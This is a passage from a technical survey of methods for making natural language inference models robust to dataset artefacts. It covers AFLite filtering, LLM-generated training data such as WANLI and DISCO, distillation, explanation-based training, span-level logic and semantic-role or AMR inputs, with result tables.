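Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of training RoBERTa on SNLI in *Generalized but not Robust?*: adding MNLI, adding copies of SNLI with random word-level edits, using Clark and colleagues' learned mixing with a penalty, and filtering out 90 per cent of SNLI with AFLite. The OOD column averages results on the non-entailed parts of HANS, GLUE's diagnostic set and the stress tests. The last column gives accuracy on SNLI test examples after automatic changes such as swapped characters and synonyms.

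| Training | SNLI (%) | OOD average (%) | Altered SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 |
| SNLI and MNLI | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 |
| Word-level edits | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 |
| Learned mixing with penalty | 81.8 | 63.4 | 80.1 |
| AFLite | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 |

Filtering has the best out-of-distribution average but by far the worst accuracy on altered text. Gokhale and colleagues conclude that a method can improve generalisation while making a model less robust to small changes, and that researchers should measure both.

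The advice is sound, but this table supports it only weakly. All ten out-of-distribution scores behind the first row, and nine of the ten behind the last, are identical to those in Le Bras and colleagues' paper, so they are not an independent replication. Those scores came from a model trained on a third of SNLI, not a tenth. The 62.6 per cent also matches the earlier result on a filtered development set. The figures in the AFLite row may therefore describe different models and different tests.

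The filtered model may not be unusually fragile either. One type of alteration barely affects the model with standard training, which scores 89.4 per cent on it. The filtered model scores 72.3 per cent on the same type, so its accuracy on unaltered SNLI is probably near 72 per cent. If so, the alterations lower its accuracy by about 8 points on average, compared with 10 for the standard model, and its poor results on altered SNLI are mainly due to its low accuracy on unaltered SNLI.

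Filtering's higher OOD average comes entirely from HANS's non-entailed pairs. Without HANS, standard training and filtering both average 68.4 per cent. On other tasks, filtering lowered average OOD accuracy, from 32.9 to 21.4 per cent in question answering and from 46.0 to 33.7 per cent in handwritten digit recognition. Adding training data from other datasets, by contrast, helped on all three tasks.

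## Can language models write the missing training data?

Training examples written by language models raise accuracy outside the original dataset, but the gains tend to shrink as the trained classifier gets larger. Some of the gains may also come from using a stronger model to choose or check the labels. Generated text costs far less than the hand edits that Kaushik and colleagues paid for.

Most projects take the same five steps:

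1. Choose what the new examples should resemble, which may be an existing dataset, its harder examples, or a list of domains.
2. Have a language model write the premises, the hypotheses or both.
3. Give each pair a label, either the one the writer was aiming for or one from another model or a person.
4. Discard pairs that look wrong, too easy or too predictable.
5. Train a smaller classifier on the rest, with or without the original data.

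### Keeping giveaway words out

A generator trained on SNLI also learns SNLI's artefacts. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis. They also trained it not to write hypotheses that fit a different label. They then used a RoBERTa-large model trained on the original dataset to discard every pair whose label received a low probability.

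Their last step, z-filtering, extends Gardner and colleagues' z-test beyond single words to pairs of adjacent words, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. The filter builds the new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it lists the features most strongly associated with each label among the examples accepted so far, and rejects any new example that has a feature on its own label's list. If "sleeping" is on the list for *contradiction*, no more contradictions with that word get in, but entailments with it still do, so the association weakens.

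The filter rejected about 85 per cent of what the SNLI generator wrote, so Wu and colleagues retrained the generator to make the listed features less likely. The table shows BERT-base's results with MNLI, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Examples | MNLI matched (%) | HANS (%) | Stress tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 382,702 | 83.9 | 54.4 ± 2.6 | 69.2 |
| MNLI and filtered new examples | 744,326 | 84.7 | 62.6 ± 5.9 | 70.1 |
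| Filtered MNLI and filtered new examples | 744,200 | 82.6 | 67.7 ± 3.5 | 69.3 |

The two larger sets are almost the same size, so quantity doesn't explain the 5-point difference between them on HANS, though with only five runs that difference could be due to chance. Neither set raised scores on the stress tests much. RoBERTa-large gained only 3 points on HANS, from 75.7 to 78.7 per cent, and less than one point on MNLI's Hard examples.

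### Imitating the examples a model finds difficult

*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) looked for patterns that are too rare in MNLI. Liu and colleagues took the quarter of MNLI on which RoBERTa-large's predictions varied most during training. For each of these examples, they found the four examples with the same label whose representations in the model were most similar, and gave all five to GPT-3 as a pattern to continue. In one of the original examples, the premise is that each part has a 5 per cent chance of being free of defects, and the hypothesis is that each part has a 95 per cent chance of having one. GPT-3 wrote a new pair in which 1 per cent of the seats are vacant and 99 per cent are occupied.

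To keep the difficult pairs, they ran each new example through the versions of RoBERTa saved after each training epoch and computed Swayamdipta and colleagues' variability score. The new examples had no confirmed label yet, so the researchers used the highest score across the three labels and kept the top-scoring half. Two crowdworkers then labelled each pair, and could revise or discard it. This left 107,885 examples, of which workers had revised only 3.5 per cent. The training set contains 102,885 of the examples.

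The next table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and chance on QNLI and HANS is 50 per cent.

| Training data | Examples | GLUE diagnostic set (%) | HANS (%) | QNLI (%) | ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 68.5 | 78.1 | 52.7 | 32.4 |
| MNLI and Wu and colleagues' examples | 754,000 | 66.4 | 80.5 | 57.7 | 33.4 |
| MNLI, SNLI and ANLI | 943,000 | 68.8 | 78.7 | 63.4 | – |
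| MNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 71.6 | 82.0 | 68.4 | 36.8 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 72.7 | 89.3 | 81.4 | 41.1 |

Training on WANLI alone beats every mixture here, and adding MNLI back lowers accuracy on HANS by 7 points. Half of the pairs in HANS are entailed, so an average of 89.3 per cent means that accuracy on each half is at least 78.6 per cent. A shift towards predicting *non-entailment* could not produce this result, so the model must have learned to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

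Contradictions are WANLI's weak point. The seeds were balanced across the three labels, but workers judged only 15 per cent of the finished pairs to be contradictions. Liu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 has difficulty writing them because it was trained on mostly coherent text. Another group trained RoBERTa-large on WANLI, and the model scored 65.6 per cent on a test made up largely of Glockner and colleagues' single-word changes, most of which are contradictions. The same model scored 85.5 per cent when trained on 100,000 SNLI examples. Training on WANLI also gave a score 13 points lower than training on SNLI on the stress tests.

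### Editing premises automatically

Those comparisons come from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, who automated the counterfactual edits that Kaushik and colleagues had bought from crowdworkers. They selected ambiguous SNLI examples, split each premise into phrases, and asked GPT-3 to replace one phrase so that a different label would fit the unchanged hypothesis. Simple rules removed edits that relied on negation words or on heavy overlap with the hypothesis. A DeBERTa model then measured how far each edit from premise $a$ to $a'$ had raised the probability of the intended label $l'$:

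$$\Delta = p(l' \mid a', b) - p(l' \mid a, b)$$

An edit that raises this probability from 0.05 to 0.90 scores 0.85 and is probably kept, while one that raises it only to 0.20 scores 0.15 and is probably discarded. About 75,000 examples remained after filtering.

| Training data for RoBERTa-large | Examples | Stress tests (%) | MNLI matched, Hard (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 69.5 | 78.0 | 65.8 |
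| Part of SNLI and hand edits | 108,330 | 71.3 | 79.0 | 65.5 |
| Part of SNLI and GPT-3's edits | 165,418 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 70.1 |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 72.4 | 78.5 | 73.1 |

GPT-3's edits helped more than adding 450,000 SNLI examples did on the first two tests, but less on HANS. Huang and colleagues had found hand edits no better than the same number of ordinary examples, partly because the edits repeated so much wording. GPT-3's edits are far more varied, with a self-similarity score of 0.23 compared with 0.79 for the hand edits (1 means constant repetition). That may be why they work better, although using DeBERTa to select which edits to keep could also have passed on some of what it had learned.

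In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes uses edits to target known artefacts. The method finds the word pairs in SNLI hypotheses that best predict a label, such as "is sleeping", and has GPT-5 mini edit the premise until the label changes. Each phrase then occurs equally often with two labels. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the edits, and the method removes any that either model rejects.

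Training only on these pairs could make a network forget the original task, so each epoch combines the same 29,262 originals and edits with 29,262 newly sampled SNLI examples. ELECTRA-small got both members of a pair right 81.0 per cent of the time, up from 63.5, and its SNLI accuracy was 88.4 per cent, compared with 89.4 for the model trained normally. But the 468 test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs, so the gain on pairs is closer to an in-distribution result than to evidence of better inference on unfamiliar text.

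Counterfactuals written by language models can also do harm. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that adding them lowered accuracy on human-annotated counterfactuals for the English part of XNLI, a multilingual NLI dataset. Adding counterfactuals in several languages at once, however, helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

### More domains and longer premises

Edited premises are still photo captions, but Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, generated the premises too. They had a version of Google's PaLM 2 suggest kinds of text, chose 38 by hand, including recipes, legal documents and fan forums, and generated short premises (21 words on average) and paragraph-length ones (60 words on average) for each. A second model, which had 540 billion parameters and which they had adapted to the task using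 MNLI, wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise, producing 684,929 examples.

They trained T5 models of three sizes and evaluated them on TRUE, a collection of eleven datasets for testing whether a text is consistent with its source. Each score below is the percentage chance that the model ranks a consistent text above an inconsistent one, so guessing would score 50.

| Training data | T5-small (60 million parameters) | T5-large (770 million) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
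|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| MNLI, ANLI and WANLI | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Synthetic, 38 domains | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

For the largest model, training on the synthetic data only matches training on a mixture of existing datasets. A sample of 392,000 synthetic examples, the size of MNLI, did about as well as the full set, so the benefit doesn't come from quantity. Text length may explain more of the benefit. Training T5-small on the synthetic data instead of MNLI gains an average of 14 points on TRUE's five summarisation datasets, where the source is usually a long document, and 4 points on the other six.

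On other NLI datasets, the synthetic data was roughly as good as MNLI. T5-XXL scored 57.9 per cent on ANLI when trained on the synthetic data and 55.4 per cent when trained on MNLI. On WANLI's test set, the two scores were about the same. Data made for a specific application can do better. When Hosseini and colleagues trained T5-XXL on TrueTeacher, a set of machine-written summaries labelled for consistency, the model scored 88.1 on TRUE.

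In *Rule Discovery for Natural Language Inference Data Generation Using Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Han, Hwang and Lee (2025) extended a set of 15 rules from earlier work for turning one sentence into another. They used an out-of-distribution detector to find SNLI pairs that none of those rules could produce, and derived four more rules from those pairs. A language model then followed the rules to write new examples. Adding these examples raised accuracy by 0.85 points with 2,000 SNLI examples, but by only 0.15 points with 550,000. "Out of distribution" here means outside the rules' coverage, so the method covers more of SNLI's own distribution and does not directly target any other.

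### Learning from a larger teacher

A trained NLI model can label generated text without committing to a single answer. In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher gives to each label. Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, minimised the squared difference between the student's probabilities $p$ and the teacher's $q$,

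$$\sum_{n}\sum_{c}\left(p_{n,c} - q_{n,c}\right)^2$$

over examples $n$ and labels $c$. The teacher and student had both trained on SNLI. GPT-3 then wrote 47,955 pairs in the style of four of MNLI's training genres, from prompts as brief as a request for an extract from a travel guide. All the text generation in the project cost about $100.

| Teacher and student | MNLI matched, ordinary distillation (%) | With generated text (%) | MNLI mismatched, ordinary distillation (%) | With generated text (%) |
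|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT to TinyBERT | 55.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| DeBERTa to BERT | 75.6 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| DeBERTa to DeBERTa | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.7 |

These gains are small, but they are averages of ten runs, and most of the earlier methods Stacey and Rei found had gained less than a point on this test or lost accuracy. The teacher, DeBERTa, scores almost 10 points higher than BERT on the matched half, and distillation with generated text closed only a quarter of that gap.

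The generated text had little effect on accuracy for examples that contradict SNLI's shortcuts. To improve it, Stacey and Rei adapted Just Train Twice to distillation, repeating the training examples that the student got wrong. TinyBERT's accuracy on SNLI's Hard examples rose from 60.0 to 65.9 per cent, but its MNLI scores fell by almost 2 points. Combining the repeated examples with the generated text kept the gain on Hard examples and most of the improvement on MNLI.

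GPT-3 has also been used to generate training pairs to counter the word-overlap shortcut. It wrote one sentence, then wrote a second from a shuffled list of the first sentence's words. Training with 4,695 of these pairs raised a small RoBERTa student's accuracy on HANS from 61.8 to 65.1 per cent. Repeating the minority examples, without any generated text, gave a slightly higher score of 65.9 per cent.

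### Wrong labels and easy examples

Stacey and Rei trained TinyBERT on examples written by GPT-3, labelling each one with the label GPT-3 had been asked to write for. Accuracy on MNLI fell by about 9 points, to 45.6 per cent on the matched half. Accuracy on SNLI hardly changed, so an in-distribution test would not have revealed the damage. The same examples helped when TinyBERT was trained on a teacher model's probabilities instead of those labels.

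Newer or larger language models write training data more reliably, though still imperfectly. The table shows how often people agreed with the labels. The checkers and the samples differ, so only large gaps in agreement mean much.

| Writer | Source of the check | What decides the label | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Proebsting and Poliak | The writer | 94.3 |
| Mistral 7b | Proebsting and Poliak | The writer | 83.7 |
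| GPT-3 | Chen and colleagues | The intended label, checked by DeBERTa | 83.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | Hosseini and colleagues | The writer | 80.4 |
| PaLM 2 for Chat | Proebsting and Poliak | The writer | 77.0 |

Error rates vary by label. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with all of GPT-4's contradictions in their sample, but with only 84 per cent of its entailments and 62 per cent of PaLM 2's. Some disagreements are about borderline cases. In one of Hosseini and colleagues' premises, the writer promises a video with the solution once their phone finishes resetting, and the annotators split on whether that entails that the writer has already solved the problem.

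Filtering out wrong labels also tends to remove difficult examples. Wu and colleagues' filter keeps only pairs that a model trained on the original data already labels confidently, so it will discard a correct example of a construction that the model gets wrong. For WANLI, Liu and colleagues instead kept examples the model was unsure of, and then had to pay people to label them. Training a student model on a teacher's probabilities is a less expensive compromise because the student can learn the teacher's uncertainty, but it also learns the teacher's confident errors.

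Language models that are too weak also produce easy examples. When Hosseini and colleagues tried a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, many of its entailed hypotheses were pieces of the premise and many of its contradictions were simple negations, leaving the same overlap and negation shortcuts in the data.

Human review doesn't remove every artefact either. A classifier given only the hypothesis scores 41.6 per cent on WANLI, compared with 49.6 on an equal amount of MNLI, so that shortcut is weaker. But a classifier given only the premise scores 42.9 per cent on WANLI. In MNLI the premise alone gives no clue to the label, because workers wrote one hypothesis for each label for every premise. For WANLI, GPT-3 wrote new premises and hypotheses together, from a different set of examples for each label, which left clues in both.

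### Better examples or more variety?

New examples could help simply by showing a model more varied wording. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, ran an experiment that separates this effect from that of their own method. They observed that small student models fall further behind their teachers on out-of-distribution tests than on in-distribution ones. In their method, GPT-4.1 mini paraphrases each training example five times, varying its style, length and sentence structure. If the teacher's answers to the original and its five paraphrases differ by an average of $D_i$, the example gets the weight $e^{-D_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight falls as $D_i$ grows. The student therefore learns more from examples that the teacher answers consistently.

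| Student | Training | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 71 million parameters | Ordinary distillation | 82.0 | 52.3 | 78.3 |
| DeBERTa | With paraphrases | 85.3 | 61.0 | 80.2 |
| DeBERTa | With paraphrases and weights | 84.7 | 61.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 494 million parameters | Ordinary distillation | 81.9 | 51.7 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | With paraphrases | 82.5 | 52.8 | 77.0 |
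| Qwen 2.5 | With paraphrases and weights | 83.2 | 55.0 | 80.6 |

For DeBERTa, the paraphrases account for nearly all of the 9-point gain on HANS. The weights seem to matter more for Qwen, but they can't change the training much, because Kannangara and Dutta report that the effective sample size after weighting is at least 95 per cent of the number of examples. HANS scores vary a lot in these experiments. In a separate test with the same number of paraphrases, the full method scored 56.3 per cent on HANS, 5 points below the result in the table, though its MNLI and SNLI scores were similar.

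Their proof that weighting reduces reliance on shortcuts assumes that the teacher's shortcut errors are random noise with zero mean, so it doesn't cover systematic dataset bias. A teacher that always answers *contradiction* when it sees a negation would give the same answer to every paraphrase that keeps the negation, so its wrong answers would get full weight.

Stacey and Rei's results also suggest that variety matters. GPT-3 imitated only the genres in MNLI's matched half, but performance improved at least as much on the mismatched half, which contains five other genres. The gain therefore didn't depend on closely matching the test genre.

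WANLI's results are harder to explain by variety alone. Adding SNLI and ANLI to MNLI brought in photo captions, Wikipedia passages and adversarial hypotheses, but raised HANS accuracy by less than a point. WANLI, which is a ninth of the size of that mixture, raised it by 11 points. Choosing difficult patterns probably accounts for some of the difference, since Swayamdipta and colleagues gained almost 2 points on GLUE's diagnostic set just by training on the most ambiguous third of MNLI. WANLI gained about 4 points on the same set. But WANLI changed the choice of patterns, the writer and the labelling procedure at once, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to test these changes separately because every variant would have needed its own human labels.

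## Do explanations, logical structure or linguistic knowledge help?

Teaching a model why a label holds helps most when training examples are scarce. When models train on all of SNLI, human explanations add less than one point of accuracy on MNLI, and models that write their own explanations often do worse than models that learn only labels. With about a thousand training examples, the gains are larger for models that judge a hypothesis piece by piece or whose training includes a written statement of the task's principle.

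Debiasing and reweighting discourage a model from using certain cues but don't teach it what to use instead, and the labels give little guidance. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the label *contradiction* doesn't show whether the reason is the dog, the bed or the sleeping.

### Training attention on the words that matter

For e-SNLI (Camburu and others, 2018), crowdworkers explained SNLI's labels by highlighting the important words and writing a sentence. For the pair above, the explanation is that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei used these explanations to train BERT's attention in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021). Each layer of BERT has 12 attention heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the words of the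 input. BERT's classifier reads the output at a marker at the start of the input, so they trained the last layer's attention weights from that marker to the other words.

Let $e_i$ be 1 if word $i$ appears in the explanation and 0 if it doesn't, leaving out common words such as "a" and "is". The target weight is $d_i = e_i / \sum_k e_k$, and the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{NLI}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_{h,i} - d_i\right)^2$$

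where $L_{\text{NLI}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $a_{h,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to word $i$, and $H$ is the number of heads trained this way. In the example, "dog" occurs in both sentences and "swims" and "sleeping" once each, so each of these four positions has a target of 0.25. A head that puts all its weight on a full stop, as BERT's heads often do, has a squared error of 1.25. At test time the model sees only the premise and hypothesis.

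Training three heads worked best. The table gives averages over 25 runs of BERT trained on SNLI.

| Test set | Standard (%) | With explanations (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8 | 90.2 | +0.4 |
| SNLI, Hard examples | 79.4 | 80.2 | +0.8 |
| MNLI matched | 72.3 | 73.2 | +0.9 |
| MNLI mismatched | 72.5 | 73.4 | +0.8 |
| HANS | 56.8 | 58.4 | +1.6 |
| ANLI | 31.8 | 31.4 | −0.4 |

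With this many runs, the gains on SNLI and MNLI are unlikely to be luck, although the gain on HANS is no longer significant after correcting for testing on seven datasets. The content of the explanations matters too, since accuracy on SNLI and MNLI fell below that of ordinary BERT when Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights among the words. Training all 12 heads raised the share of attention on the premise from about 23 to 51 per cent, which fits the improvement on examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

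However, marking words can't show how they relate. In "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", every noun and verb matters, but the label depends on who paid whom. That may be why performance on HANS improves so little.

### Models that write explanations

Written explanations can express such relations, but early attempts to use them gained little. Camburu and others had a model write an explanation and then predict the label from it, without a significant improvement on SNLI or MNLI. Kumar and Talukdar's *NILE* (2020) writes one explanation for each possible label and then chooses between them. Its explanations were more often correct than those of the explain-then-predict model, including on MNLI, but its label accuracy fell both in and out of distribution, according to Stacey and colleagues. They also rebuilt LIREx, a similar system from 2021, using BERT. It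 gained 1.0 points on SNLI and lost 0.9 on MNLI, with about four times as many parameters as the BERT model it was compared with.

Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, wrote explanation templates to go with HANS's sentence templates. For a sentence in which the psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist, for example, the explanation is "the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist". One BERT model learned to write these explanations from up to 16 examples per template, and another predicted the label from the sentences and the explanation together. This approach always did worse than training on labels alone, even where the generated explanations closely matched the wording of the real ones.

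When the input contained unfamiliar nouns, 99 per cent of the explanations mentioned people or places that weren't in it. The explanation for one pair about chaplains and a singer was about psychologists, a musician and strategists. Supplying the true explanations at test time raised accuracy greatly, but this doesn't prove that the classifier could follow them, because the phrase "we do not know" occurs only in explanations of non-entailed pairs and so reveals the label.

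Writing the label before the explanation avoids this problem, because a bad explanation can no longer change the answer. Any benefit must then come from training, whereas a language model that reasons before it answers can also use that reasoning to choose its answer. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained six models of 140 to 774 million parameters this way, on 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI examples. The table shows results for BART-large, one of the models that benefited, after training on 1,000 examples.

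| Test set | Labels only (%) | With explanations (points) | With shuffled explanations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 84.6 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| SNLI, Hard examples | 73.7 | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Hand-edited counterfactual pairs | 71.2 | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| HANS | 50.2 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

With more training data, explanations tended to lower accuracy on the SNLI examples where shortcuts fail, for every model except BART-large. They also lowered the accuracy of the two T5 models on HANS at every training size. Within each model family, the larger model generally gained more or lost less. A practitioner with a small model and plenty of labeled data therefore has little reason to add explanations to improve robustness.

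Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of such models, *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. They trained 402 versions of T5-Large and 302 of OLMo-7B to give a label and an explanation, and tested them on 19 OOD datasets. Nine of the datasets are NLI, six are fact-checking and four are about errors in machine-written summaries. The training data came from e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations by GPT-3. The table gives average F1 scores.

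| Model | Training data | NLI | Fact-checking | Summaries | HANS alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | All of e-SNLI | 58.4 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 58.2 |
| T5-Large | All of e-FEVER | 55.7 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 43.3 |
| OLMo-7B | e-SNLI, 128 per label | 55.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 51.7 |
| OLMo-7B | e-FEVER, 128 per label | 61.0 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 65.9 |

Yang and colleagues found that the choice of source dataset mattered more than how they selected examples from it, and that a few examples per label did about as well as the full set. In the table, the choice of source changes OLMo's average over all 19 datasets by 7.5 points, but T5's by only 0.6. T5 had already been trained on MNLI and other NLI data, so it probably had less to learn from either source.

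But the experiment can't show whether explanations helped, because it has no models trained on labels alone. Yang and colleagues also report that models with better explanations predict labels better. Part of that link arises because they automatically score each explanation against the correct label, so a convincing explanation of a wrong answer still gets a low score.

### Splitting the text and applying rules

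Another approach is to build some of the logic of NLI into the model. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) splits the hypothesis into short spans and uses BERT to classify each one against the premise. The hypothesis is a contradiction if any span is contradicted, entailed if every span is entailed, and neutral otherwise. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black wetsuit walking out of the water, and the hypothesis adds that he is "carrying a surfboard". That span is neutral and the premise supports all the others, so the whole hypothesis is neutral.

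This method, SLR-NLI, scored 90.3 per cent on SNLI, compared with 90.8 for ordinary BERT. It did help when training data was limited to 1,000 SNLI examples with their explanations, raising accuracy from 48.5 to 54.8 per cent on MNLI's matched half and from 49.2 to 57.1 on the mismatched half. Three debiasing losses, including the product of experts, lowered accuracy on both halves in the same setting. SLR-NLI also gained about 7 points on MNLI after training on 1,000 examples from SICK, which has no explanations, so the splitting itself must account for much of the improvement. These scores are still low compared with those of BERT trained on all of SNLI, which gets over 72 per cent on MNLI.

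HANS accuracy stayed at 50 per cent. Splitting "The doctor paid the actor" into spans does not help when the error is in how the spans fit together. The model can also rely on a shortcut when it judges a single span. If it has learned to treat "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction, it can make the same mistake when it sees only "is sleeping".

For datasets with long premises, it makes more sense to split the premise. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023), in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, had GPT-3 turn each ANLI premise into a list of facts, and trained DeBERTa to compare each fact with the hypothesis. Their system is called FGLR. It gives every fact one score for contradicting the hypothesis and another for entailing it, and applies these rules:

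1. If any contradiction score is above 0.5, answer *contradiction*.
2. Otherwise, if any entailment score is above 0.5, answer *entailment*.
3. Otherwise, answer *neutral*.

One premise is about an album by the Australian singer Marina Prior. Suppose the hypothesis is that the album reached the top ten of the ARIA chart, and the model gives these scores, made up for illustration:

| Fact from the premise | Contradicts | Entails |
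|---|---|---|
| The album came out in November 1992. | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| It peaked at number 23 on the ARIA chart. | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| It was certified gold. | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The chart position alone makes the label *contradiction*, regardless of the other facts. A user can see which fact determined the label, which would be useful when checking a summary.

Nobody has to label the individual facts. If $s_i$ is the contradiction score of fact $i$, and $y$ is 1 when the whole pair is a contradiction and 0 when it isn't, part of the training loss is

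$$\left(\max_i s_i - y\right)^2$$

For a contradiction, the loss pushes the highest score towards 1. For any other pair, it pushes the highest score towards 0, which keeps all the scores low. In the example, the loss is 0.005, but it would be 0.86 if the correct label were *neutral*.

The next table compares FGLR with an ordinary DeBERTa-base, both trained on ANLI. ConTRoL tests reasoning over long passages, RTE comes from the early entailment competitions, and WNLI requires working out what a pronoun refers to.

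| Model | ANLI (%) | ConTRoL (%) | RTE (%) | WNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base, whole premise | 58.5 | 53.7 | 85.0 | 59.6 |
| DeBERTa-base, separate facts without retraining | 54.9 | 46.6 | 77.2 | 74.6 |
| FGLR | 60.7 | 49.1 | 80.8 | 70.7 |

FGLR does better in distribution but worse on two of the three out-of-distribution sets. Its rules require a single fact to entail the whole hypothesis, so it can't combine two facts, which is probably necessary more often with long passages. The higher WNLI scores may come from GPT-3.5, which wrote the facts for that test and could have replaced the pronouns with names.

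Some of the gain on ANLI also comes from GPT-3, which writes one extra fact at test time after seeing the hypothesis and so may do part of the inference. Adding these facts to the version without retraining raised its ANLI score from 54.9 to 57.4 per cent. With DeBERTa-large, FGLR no longer had an advantage on ANLI, scoring 67.7 per cent against the ordinary model's 68.1.

### Semantic roles and meaning graphs

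Neither way of splitting text deals with the word-order errors that HANS tests. Semantic role labelling addresses them more directly, because it identifies who did what to whom. In "The judge by the actor stopped the banker", the judge does the stopping and the banker is stopped. The hypothesis "The banker stopped the actor" reuses words from that sentence but makes the banker the one who does the stopping.

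Cengiz and Yuret (2020), in *Joint Training with Semantic Role Labeling for Better Generalization*, trained one BERT encoder on both natural language inference and semantic role labelling, with a separate output layer for each. The role-labelling data had about 280,000 training examples. HANS accuracy rose from 62 to 66 per cent, and MNLI accuracy stayed within about half a point of the ordinary model's.

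| HANS examples | MNLI only (%) | MNLI and semantic roles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed, average of three heuristics | 98 | 95 |
| Non-entailed, lexical overlap | 51 | 71 |
| Non-entailed, subsequence | 5 | 13 |
| Non-entailed, constituent | 18 | 25 |
| Non-entailed passives (part of lexical overlap) | 1 | 51 |

The result on passives is the most interesting, because adding passive examples to MNLI had not worked for Min, McCoy and colleagues, who suspected that BERT lacked the necessary knowledge. Semantic role labelling seems to be one way to supply it. But the evidence is weak, because the table compares one run of each model, and BERT's scores on these examples vary widely between runs. Cengiz and Yuret also chose their settings using sentences built from the same templates as HANS. Accuracy on a different test, about comparisons such as "more cheerful than", rose by 5.3 points after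 they tuned on similar examples.

Researchers have also added linguistic structure directly to the input. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (2020) adds information about who did what and reports that this helps models focus on the important parts of a sentence. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tried a richer notation, Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which graphs the concepts in a sentence and the relations between them but omits details such as tense and word order. They produced the graphs with an automatic parser and averaged results over ten runs of BERT-base.

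| Input to BERT | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 84 | 52 |
| Text and AMR written out as text | 83 | 47 |
| Text and AMR encoded as a graph | 84 | 49 |
| AMR alone | 74 | 51 |

The model given only AMRs answered *entailment* for 98.3 per cent of HANS, compared with 94.7 per cent for the model given text, so the graphs strengthened the overlap heuristic. One likely reason is that AMR removes many of the small differences between sentences. If the subject and object of a sentence are swapped, its graph keeps the same concepts and only their role labels change. Combining text with AMR had the opposite effect, and the models answered *non-entailment* for about 87 per cent of HANS.

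GPT-4o showed a similar shift without any fine-tuning. Adding AMRs to its prompt raised its HANS accuracy from 82 to 87 per cent but lowered its MNLI accuracy from 91 to 75. Min and colleagues conclude that AMRs exaggerate surface differences between the sentences, which happens to help on HANS. Joint training may work better because the encoder must learn to find the roles itself and doesn't depend on a parser at test time.

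### Stating the principle of the task

Writing an explanation for every example is expensive, and much of what the explanations teach applies to the whole task. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead write the shared principle down once. Their simplest experiment shows why this could help. In every training example, the answer is both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. For instance, 13 and 17 give 15. More examples of this kind can't show which rule is right, but a written instruction to use the first number can.

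Their method trains on three versions of each example: one unchanged, one that opens with a statement of the right principle, and one that opens with a statement of a misleading one. All three have the correct answer. If their losses are $L_0$, $L_+$ and $L_-$, the total is

$$L = L_0 + \lambda\left(L_+ - \gamma L_-\right)$$

The minus sign means that training makes the correct answer less likely after the misleading statement. A $\gamma$ of 0.1 keeps this term small. At test time the model sees neither statement. On the arithmetic task, accuracy rose from 65.3 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning to 96.3 per cent when the statement named the first number.

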